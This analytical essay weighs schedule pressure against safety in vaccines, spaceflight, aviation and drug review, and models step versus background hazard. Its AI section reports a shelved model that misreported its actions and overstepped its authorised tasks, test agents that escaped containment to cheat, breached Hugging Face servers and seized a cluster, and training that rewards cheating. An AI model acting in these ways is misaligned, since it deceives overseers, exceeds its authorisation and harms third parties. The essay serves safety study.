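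The fast programmes that stayed safe differed from those that did not in what officials checked before release. GAO rated each COVID-19 vaccine on a standard scale of technical maturity. By January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had reached the level that requires a company to validate its manufacturing process and show that it can produce consistent batches. Novavax was running phase 3 trials but had not validated large-scale production, and GAO gave it a lower rating. The field trial of Salk's polio vaccine had shown that it was safe when two companies made it under 55 pages of instructions, but the vaccine licensed in 1955 came from more companies, working from five pages.

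Slower licensing might not have prevented the Cutter cases. The rules had been available in draft for eleven months, and officials could have spent another month approving the same incomplete records. But within about five weeks of the first cases, investigators learned from the industry that live virus often survived the expected treatment time. A delay of that length would probably have been enough if officials had used it to ask about the discarded batches.

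Polio vaccination then resumed quickly and stayed safe. The government suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May and began releasing vaccine under stricter rules on 13 May. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any batch released under those rules. The quick restart was also valuable. In upstate New York that summer, 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated children had paralytic polio, compared with 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children. The groups were not randomly chosen, but the difference of about 17 per 100,000 is slightly larger than the rate of paralysis among people injected with Cutter's vaccine, about 14 per 100,000. A year without any polio vaccine might therefore have done as much harm per 100,000 children as the faulty vaccine did.

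The Cutter case also shows why doctors need time to see the results of one set of injections before giving the next. Most of the vaccinated people who fell ill did so between 4 and 14 days after the injection, and children received nearly all of the vaccine within about 12 days. Of the roughly 44,000 people who received the two worst batches, 21 fell ill, about five in every 10,000. If clinics had vaccinated 10,000 children from those batches and waited three weeks, they would probably have seen the danger.

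### Can an organisation protect itself from its own deadlines?

Vaccine companies in 2020 had money and attention that most organisations never get. Regulators and NASA have tried or proposed more ordinary measures to stop schedule pressure from becoming dangerous, but there is little evidence that these measures work.

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create a technical authority, a group of engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The group would control safety requirements and decide on waivers, so a project manager could no longer waive a constraint on his own launches, as Lawrence Mulloy had done before Challenger. NASA set one up in 2005. In 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly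 because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely.

Unlike the objections on the night before Challenger's launch, this disagreement reached the top of the agency, but the objectors could not stop the flight. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without another loss. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the safe flights are weak evidence of the separate authority's effect.

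The FAA's limit on Boeing is a more direct restraint. After a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call this step unprecedented. The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing first tested its system at the new rate and FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, plans to raise monthly output by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart. A cap removes much of the reward for hurrying, because the company cannot sell aircraft it is not allowed to build, and the gaps between increases give faults time to appear.

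The cap of 38 a month mainly prevented an increase, because Boeing had recently been building fewer than 40. By late 2026 the cap was no longer the main constraint. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the supply of wings was holding Boeing back, and in November the company was still making only about 42 a month. Boeing had postponed its increase to 52 a month until the second half of 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

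Boeing's own figures suggest that quality has improved. Ortberg said that rework in final assembly had improved by 40 per cent since the start of 2025. HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027* reports that the company has halved the number of jobs finished out of sequence, the kind of work that preceded the blowout. Boeing credits a common set of criteria for deciding when an aircraft may move down the line. The figures don't measure accidents, and it is impossible to tell how much the cap contributed because the FAA also increased its oversight.

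Ortberg also said that the Renton factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month with its current safety and quality processes, and that a new line in Everett would give Boeing spare capacity to make up for problems elsewhere. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in late November the FAA had yet to finish an audit that Boeing must pass before it can deliver aircraft from the new line. Boeing is meanwhile cutting 5 per cent of its 50,000 commercial aircraft staff, and could lose some of the spare capacity it is building if the cuts include experienced factory workers.

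In 2008 an FDA spokesman said that John Jenkins, who directed new drug reviews, had authorised managers to miss a review deadline if necessary, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency still had to meet its overall targets, so managers may have been reluctant to do so. Daniel Carpenter, who had linked the deadlines to safety problems, wanted Congress to rely less on deadlines and pay for many more staff. His 2008 study covered drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, so it cannot show whether the permission improved safety.

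Cohen and colleagues proposed two remedies for the December surge in drug approvals. One would bar a regulator from approving more drugs in a month than twice the average of the previous 11 months. The limit would do little in the United States, where December accounts for 15.07 per cent of approvals and the other months average 7.72 per cent. A typical American December, at 1.95 times that average, would fall just inside it. In the other countries they studied, December's share is 21.06 per cent, almost three times the average of the other months, and the rule would delay about a third of December's approvals.

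Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would get a final re-evaluation before going on sale, for example in early January. This targets rushed decisions more directly than their other proposal and would delay patients' access by only a few weeks. But reviewers would face a pile of work straight after the holiday and might simply confirm their earlier decisions. No regulator has tested either idea, and the researchers do not claim that either is perfect.

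### What the safe programmes had in common

Spare capacity is the most consistent feature of the fast programmes that stayed safe. The COVID-19 vaccine companies had government money, extra factories and an established base for running trials. The Mars rovers had a generous budget, and the nuclear plants that raised their output did so mostly by spending less time shut down. Since much of this capacity depended on money, it is hard to say whether the capacity itself protects people or rich programmes are safer for other reasons.

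The vaccine and reactor programmes also each had an independent body with the power to stop the work, but the Cutter case shows the limits of that power. The Public Health Service had a recall under way two days after the first report, but by then most of the harm was done. Stopping quickly helps only if the results of one round of use arrive before the next round begins. The COVID-19 companies met this condition during their trials but not during mass vaccination, when millions of people received a vaccine before anyone had recognised its rarest harms. Those harms were rare enough that the programme was still safe by any ordinary standard.

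This evidence comes from very few cases. The vaccines were one programme in one emergency, the two rovers were one project, and the hundred or so American reactors shared an industry and a regulator. These cases are also well known because they turned out well, so they have the opposite selection bias to accident reports, which cover only failures. A fairer test would start with every programme that had spare capacity, an independent regulator and time to read its results, and count how many failed.

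## Does faster progress raise the danger per step, or only per year?

Waiting can also be dangerous, as it was for children not vaccinated against polio in the summer of 1955. Whether speed makes progress more dangerous overall depends on how much danger hurrying adds to each step and how much harm continues while people wait for the next one.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose that a transition from one state of technology to another takes N steps, such as 20 generations of a machine, and that engineers take s steps a year. Each step carries a hazard p(s), which may depend on the speed, and the background hazard is b a year. The transition lasts N/s years. When the risks are small, the total is about

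total risk ≈ N × p(s) + b × N/s

Take 20 steps, a hazard of 0.5 per cent per step and a background hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. At one step a year, the steps contribute 10 per cent and the background contributes 4 per cent over 20 years, a total of 14 per cent. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, which is 13.1 per cent.)

If engineers double their speed and each step is as safe as before, the hazard per year rises from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent, so a count of disasters per year would make the work look about 70 per cent more dangerous. The total hazard over the transition falls to 12 per cent, however, because the transition now takes ten years. The steps still contribute 10 per cent, and the background contributes only 2.

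If hurry makes each step riskier, the total can go either way. It rises with speed when

p'(s) > b/s²

Here p'(s) is the extra hazard per step from going slightly faster, and b/s² is the background hazard per step that the same change removes.

A convenient model of the hazard per step is p(s) = 0.5% × s^e, where s is speed and e measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If e is 0, speed has no effect on the hazard per step, and if e is 1, doubling the speed doubles it. The table shows the total hazard at two steps a year, compared with 14 per cent at one step a year.

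| e | Hazard per step | From the steps | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 10.0% | 2% | 12.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 10.7% | 2% | 12.7% |
| 0.26 | 0.60% | 12.0% | 2% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71% | 14.1% | 2% | 16.1% |

Doubling the speed therefore breaks even when e is about 0.26. The break-even point is higher for a small speed-up, because the condition then becomes

e > (b/s) / p(s)

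This is the background hazard during one step divided by the hazard of the step itself, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If e were 0.3, speeding up slightly would lower the total risk, but doubling the speed would raise it. The safest speed would be about 1.25 steps a year.

The numbers are invented, but the same ratio helps explain why speed had such different effects in earlier cases. Delaying a shuttle flight cost NASA money but caused hardly any deaths, so b was close to zero and any increase in launch hazard from hurrying made the programme more dangerous. For the COVID-19 vaccines, b was very large. By early February 2021 the disease had killed about 1,400 of every million Americans, whereas the Pfizer vaccine caused about 11 cases of anaphylaxis per million doses, so even a large e would hardly have justified waiting.

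### What the precedents suggest about e

None of the researchers who studied drugs, mines or reactors calculated e, but their results allow some rough conversions. Olson linked a drug review ten months shorter to 12 per cent more serious reactions. A typical FDA review took about 27 months before Congress introduced deadlines, so a cut to 17 months made reviews about 1.6 times as fast:

e ≈ ln(1.12) / ln(27/17) ≈ 0.11 / 0.46 ≈ 0.25

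This figure is only illustrative, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. A cut in review time from 20 months to ten would give an e of about 0.16. The choice of which period to count matters more. Companies spend about seven years testing a typical drug in people before the FDA reviews it. If those years are included, a ten-month cut is a speed-up of less than 10 per cent, and e is about 1.2. Reports of side effects are also a poor measure of harm.

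| Precedent | Change in speed | Change in harm | Rough e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews (Olson) | Ten months shorter | 12% more serious reactions | 0.25 |
| Drug reviews (Grabowski and Wang) | Shorter reviews | No significant link | About 0 |
| Reactor licences (Benson) | 1% shorter review | 0.4% more incident reports | 0.4 |
| Mines (Charles and colleagues), injury rate | 0.33% more hours worked | 0.15% higher rate per worker | 0.45 |
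| Mines (Charles and colleagues), total injuries | 0.33% more hours worked | 0.14% more injuries | Below 0 |
| Reactors sold by utilities (Hausman) | Higher output | No increase | 0 or below |

The estimates run from below zero to 0.45, a range that includes both break-even points in the example. Benson's figure is probably too high, because slow construction lengthened some reviews. The two figures for mines contradict each other.

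The value of e may also vary with speed. Recalls at car plants rose only above about 98 per cent of capacity, so e was near zero over most of the range and large at the end. With a curve like that, the safest speed is just below the point where an organisation runs out of slack, because going slower only adds background hazard.

### What it costs to wait for a drug

The best-known attempt to compare the two kinds of harm is *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun 2007), which examines the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. It estimates that faster review brought benefits of $18 billion to $31 billion and safety costs of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

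To estimate the benefits, Philipson's team studied 663 drugs sold between 1998 and 2002. Approval times fell by about 2 per cent a year before the Act and by 9 to 10 per cent a year after it. The team calculated how much more the drugs were worth to companies and patients because they arrived sooner, discounting later years at 3 per cent.

To estimate the costs, the team counted the deaths that doctors, patients and companies had reported to the FDA for drugs approved under the Act that later left the market. The deaths represented about 55,600 lost years of life, and the team valued each year at $100,000 to $300,000.

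Some of the team's choices make the Act look worse than it was. The team assumed that the drug caused every reported death, that without the Act the FDA would have rejected all the withdrawn drugs, and that those drugs had helped nobody. Other choices make the Act look better than it was, because they left out illness that did not kill, deaths that nobody reported, and harm from drugs that stayed on sale. "At most" is therefore too strong a description of the harm to safety.

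The benefit estimate is weaker than it seems because it is based on sales and prices, not patients' health, so a drug that sold well but did little would count as a large gain. About $11 billion of the total went to companies. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006) summarises an earlier version of the research, which put the gain to consumers at $5 billion to $19 billion, almost the same range as the safety cost.

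That summary also credits faster access with saving the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with 56,000 lost. The saved years are the dollar gains divided by $100,000 per year of life. At $300,000, the top of the researchers' own range, the gains are worth only 60,000 to 103,000 years. The Act still comes out ahead, but by only about 4,000 years at the lower end.

Philipson had advised the head of the FDA in 2003 and 2004, which is some reason for caution, though the researchers themselves listed most of the biases in their cost estimate. The study is good evidence that the background term can be as large as the harm from hurrying, but it doesn't show that the Act struck the best balance between the two.

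### State risk and step risk

Researchers who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, use similar arithmetic. Many of them are longtermists, who think future generations' interests should weigh heavily in present decisions. They care less about how many people a transition harms than about whether humanity survives it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a state risk as one that grows with the time spent in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and in general does not depend on how long the move takes. In the formula, b is a state risk and p is a step risk with e equal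 to 0.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the same sum in continuous form for a company developing AI. F is the capability of its best model, which runs from 0 to 1, and t'(F) is the time spent per unit of progress:

H = ∫ h(F) t'(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The total hazard before any safety research, H, is the sum of a state hazard of h per month and a step hazard of k per unit of progress. Making the same progress more slowly increases the total state hazard, because it takes more months, but doesn't change the total step hazard.

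Gan's state hazard comes from having the technology in use, unlike the background hazard of an untreated disease. New drugs reduce the background hazard, but a more capable and dangerous technology can raise the state hazard. Time spent near the end of such a transition is then much more dangerous than time spent near the beginning.

### Growth and existential risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) revises a model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. It begins with state risk alone, where the annual chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Society has to pass through every level, so faster progress shortens its time at the dangerous ones. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, whatever the speed.

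In this model, stopping technological progress is eventually fatal because the present hazard would continue forever. Even a world that returned to the technology of 1924 would repeat the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the following century, and if it did so often enough, it would presumably not survive.

The benefit of a temporary acceleration can be small, however. In the researchers' worked example, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

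They then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern the researchers call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth brings larger risks each year but fewer years of risk, because it takes society less time to become rich enough to invest heavily in safety.

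The result is less clear when the danger comes from the steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual hazard rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ (zeta). In the notation used above, the annual hazard from the steps is s × p(s), which rises as s to the power 1 + e, so ζ is 1 + e. Without a safety policy, acceleration raises total risk if ζ is above 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1 and has no effect if ζ equals 1. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology is one pull of the trigger, ζ equals 1.

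A government that responds well to danger raises the break-even point. Once it has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if

e > β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how quickly the hazard falls as society gives up consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model requires β to be above 1, and economists often put γ at 2 or less. With those values, e would have to be above 1, which is more than twice the highest estimate in the table of precedents, for acceleration to do harm.

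I would not rely on that margin. It assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this isn't true of the protective equipment each laboratory needs. It isn't true of drug reviewers either, since an official finishing one application in December has no time for another. The model also assumes that governments choose the best policy, but in the Challenger, 737 MAX and Cutter vaccine cases, people with the power to stop did not act in time.

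In their own counter-example, faster progress is disastrous because safety doesn't speed up with it. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time t as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology moves. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

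In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, took this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. But it also quotes the researchers' statement that faster growth increases the risk from new steps if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which in the formula means any e above 0. Their finding that the safest growth rate is positive is also modest, since it follows whenever there is any background hazard. That rate could still be lower than the present one.

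### How long to wait before a dangerous step

The counter-example suggests another way speed can do harm. Suppose hurry has no direct effect on the hazard of a step, but safety research cuts the hazard of every later step by a steady 10 per cent a year, whatever the pace. In the example with 20 steps, the steps would then contribute 4.3 per cent at one step a year and 6.3 per cent at two. Adding the background risk gives a total of about 8.3 per cent at either speed.

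If safety research improved safety by only 5 per cent a year, doubling the speed of progress would lower the total risk from 10.3 to 9.9 per cent, because waiting would achieve little. At 20 per cent a year, doubling the speed would lower it from 6.5 to 6.3 per cent, because the steps would soon be safe anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a similar pattern in the timing of a single dangerous launch. Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour launching early, and the longest delays are worthwhile at rates in between.

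Bostrom's paper concerns AI far more capable than people, and he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to extend this to 1,400. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress slow. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full use, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. His phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

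These conclusions depend heavily on what counts as background hazard. Bostrom considers only people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that background, a hazard of 0.5 per cent per step and one step a year, going slightly faster would raise the total only if e were above 1.5. With the background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the threshold is 0.2. If the only background hazard were natural extinction, which they cite as less than one chance in 870,000 a year, going faster would be more dangerous overall if speed made each step even slightly riskier.

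A longtermist would therefore usually accept a longer delay than Bostrom's paper recommends. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, but notes his own 2003 finding that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, doubts he will reach 65 before AI brings disaster.

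Delay matters more in Gan's model. Accumulated safety knowledge lowers both kinds of hazard, so extra time helps if researchers use it well. In the main scenario, proceeding at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing for a year at the start cuts that chance to 40 per cent. The pause itself adds little hazard because the early models are the least dangerous.

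The 40 per cent, however, is an input that Gan took from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match it. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumed, no rule could both keep the monthly hazard under Gan's ceiling and limit the delay to a year. Nobody has measured this productivity.

Gan's pause comes at the start, when waiting does little harm, while Bostrom's comes near the end, when there is more to learn from. Which is better depends on whether early research still helps protect later systems. In the shuttle programme, engineers relied on early research into mild O-ring damage and were misled when the damage got worse.

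The effect of speed on risk may also depend on why people hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a game-theory paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), finds that giving each competing firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. The effect on risk changes direction at a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

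### Assumed hazards and recoverable accidents

All these models assume some relationship between hazard and speed or growth. Jones assumes each step is equally dangerous at any pace, and so does Gan, apart from the effect of safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which estimates the risk of extinction from AI, uses a hazard that rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption. Steady growth then adds the same amount to the hazard each year, whereas a hazard proportional to consumption would double whenever consumption doubled. The paper describes its choice as conservative, but there is no data on such extinctions from which to estimate the curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if other plausible models reverse their result, only evidence can settle which is right.

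Recoverable accidents can supply some of that evidence, but they are a weak guide to irrecoverable ones. People can fix the cause of a recoverable accident before they take the next step, as NASA did after Challenger and the government did after the Cutter cases. These repairs reduce the measured harm from hurried steps, and nobody could make them after an extinction.

Speed also has a benefit, but only in work where failures are recoverable. A company that takes small steps quickly finds its mistakes sooner, and with little harm if few people are exposed each time. Where the first serious failure is final, people have to find faults through tests and near misses, and a good record on small accidents may be a poor guide to the risk of large ones, as at Macondo.

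These differences suggest that estimates of e from drugs and mines are too low for irrecoverable steps. On the other hand, people may prepare far more carefully when they know they have only one attempt, though the crews and managers in most of the accidents did not think they were taking that kind of risk.

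## Is AI being developed under the same kind of pressure?

After the loss of Columbia, NASA's managers denied that there had been any schedule pressure, but the heads of the leading AI companies say openly that their industry is moving too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed the idea. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, as writing that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

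These statements are good evidence that the people who set the pace are worried about it, but weaker evidence that anyone has cut safety work to meet a date. The head of a leading company may also gain from limits that hold back its rivals.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

The most specific reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but now sometimes had only days. One tester said they had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

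If those accounts are right, OpenAI shortened tests and committed to a launch before it had the results, as the Pentagon nearly did with the V-22. But most of the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI said that automated tests now did the work faster. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from April 2025, describes a "growing suite of automated evaluations" designed to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower studies by experts. Running a long test and a short one on the same model would show whether the short one misses anything the long one finds.

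That month 12 former OpenAI employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), they argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. Their argument was a prediction made in a legal dispute, so it adds little to the newspaper reports.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

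OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under a clause added in 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework objected to the clause.

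According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who answer for OpenAI's commercial results can therefore overrule its safety advisers. After Columbia, the accident board wanted NASA to separate those two roles.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. Its later call for a slowdown is consistent with this argument, because Amodei asked every company to slow down together.

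Neither policy shows that a company has relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, and the earlier industries had no close equivalent to either. Competition from Airbus put pressure on Boeing's managers, but it could not change the FAA's rules. An AI company that writes its own safety rules can loosen them openly when a competitor moves first, without the slow drift that Rasmussen described.

### Delayed and shelved models

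In 2026 safety work also delayed releases. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, and said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". GPT-6 Astra reached a limited set of organisations on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

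The delay lasted about four weeks, far less than the shuttle's grounding after Challenger. But the length of a pause matters less than what people change during it, as the quick and safe restart of polio vaccination showed. OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly, monitored more of its training, and added an alignment test that models must pass before internal use.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer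 conference.

This is the best evidence that managers do not always put the schedule first. OpenAI's managers had a planned date and customers waiting, and they still acted on the test results. Thiokol's managers, in a similar position the night before Challenger launched, overruled their engineers. The decision was easier for OpenAI, though, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and stood to lose only an improved version. OpenAI also chose the tests and set the standard, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a model would have to be to fail.

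Anthropic told Axios that it might slow or hold back releases even when doing so was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security.

### What staff say

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that a company that delays a release can lose customers and its technical lead.

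Most of these doubts are about whether anyone can control the models, not about deadlines. A model that nobody knows how to control would be dangerous on any schedule, although a slower schedule would leave more time to learn how. The fear about profit is closer to schedule pressure, but it concerns future decisions. None of the published accounts describes anyone skipping a particular test in 2026 to meet a deadline.

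It is also hard to know how common these views are, because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Boeing's survey of the employees who acted for the FAA was more reliable because contented employees answered too. A similar survey at the AI companies, with published results, would be more informative than two dozen anonymous conversations.

### How fast the models are improving

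The best outside measurement of the pace of AI development comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's scores on a set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent range is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

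Suppose that each unit of progress on the benchmarks is one step. If each step is as safe as before, the hazard per year has risen 1.9 times. If hurry makes each step more dangerous, at the highest rate implied by the drug, mine and reactor studies (e = 0.45), the hazard per step has also risen by about a third:

1.9^0.45 ≈ 1.33

The hazard per year would then be about 2.5 times as high (1.9 × 1.33). This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured e for AI.

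METR's estimate does not measure schedule pressure, either. Injuries rose in the mines when managers asked people to work more hours, whereas Anthropic has sped up mainly by giving its researchers better tools, which need not exhaust anyone. But safety work may not speed up as much, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counter-example, faster progress is disastrous for that reason. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which would help if the models doing the checking are reliable.

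Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, estimating that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that either people overestimate how much AI helps them or much of the extra output does not improve the models.

The public cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement and adds that Amodei called for a slower pace while METR was still investigating. Progress at twice the old rate is hard to reconcile with that call, although two months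 is little time for a policy change to show in the scores.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. This resembles a decision made before there was enough evidence, but METR's finding is about the quality of the argument and includes no mention of a deadline.

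### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, able to act on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to contain them. The agents got out and, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

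| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a shared software server | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, after taking administrator control of it | Rebuilt it and closed the known gaps |
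| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Began stopping the tests after an alert |

The decision of 27 June looks like a case of discounting a warning, as happened at Macondo. The restart on 7 July resembles NASA's handling of falling foam, because OpenAI ran the tests again before those leading the response understood that agents had been using the server to message one another. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

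It is less clear that hurry was responsible. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible test questions, training that rewarded persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their tasks, and does not list haste as a cause. The on-call staff may not have understood what they were seeing, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind. Cost could also have played a part. OpenAI had not been monitoring every run that used tools, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing bill for the work it covers. It has not said that it left some runs unmonitored to save money.

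Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did in great detail, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response before the break-in.

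No published investigation appears to have traced a harmful AI incident to haste. This is only weak evidence that haste is harmless, because the investigators of the best-documented incident did not examine the company's decisions.

### Routes without a match

Speed also contributed to accidents by leaving staff tired or overloaded, as in the shuttle's liquid oxygen incident and injuries in several industries. There are no published records of working hours at AI companies to compare with their incidents, so there is little evidence on whether the same is happening there.

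The other similarity is an early commitment to a design that is then hard to change. Reinforcement learning is one of the main sources of recent progress, but it can also teach models to cheat for a higher reward. Companies now add monitors to catch the cheating, which looks like working around a fault instead of removing it, as critics accused Boeing of doing. However, Boeing could have made MCAS compare two sensors, while it is not known whether AI companies would have found a safer training method if they had taken longer.

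### The record an investigation would need

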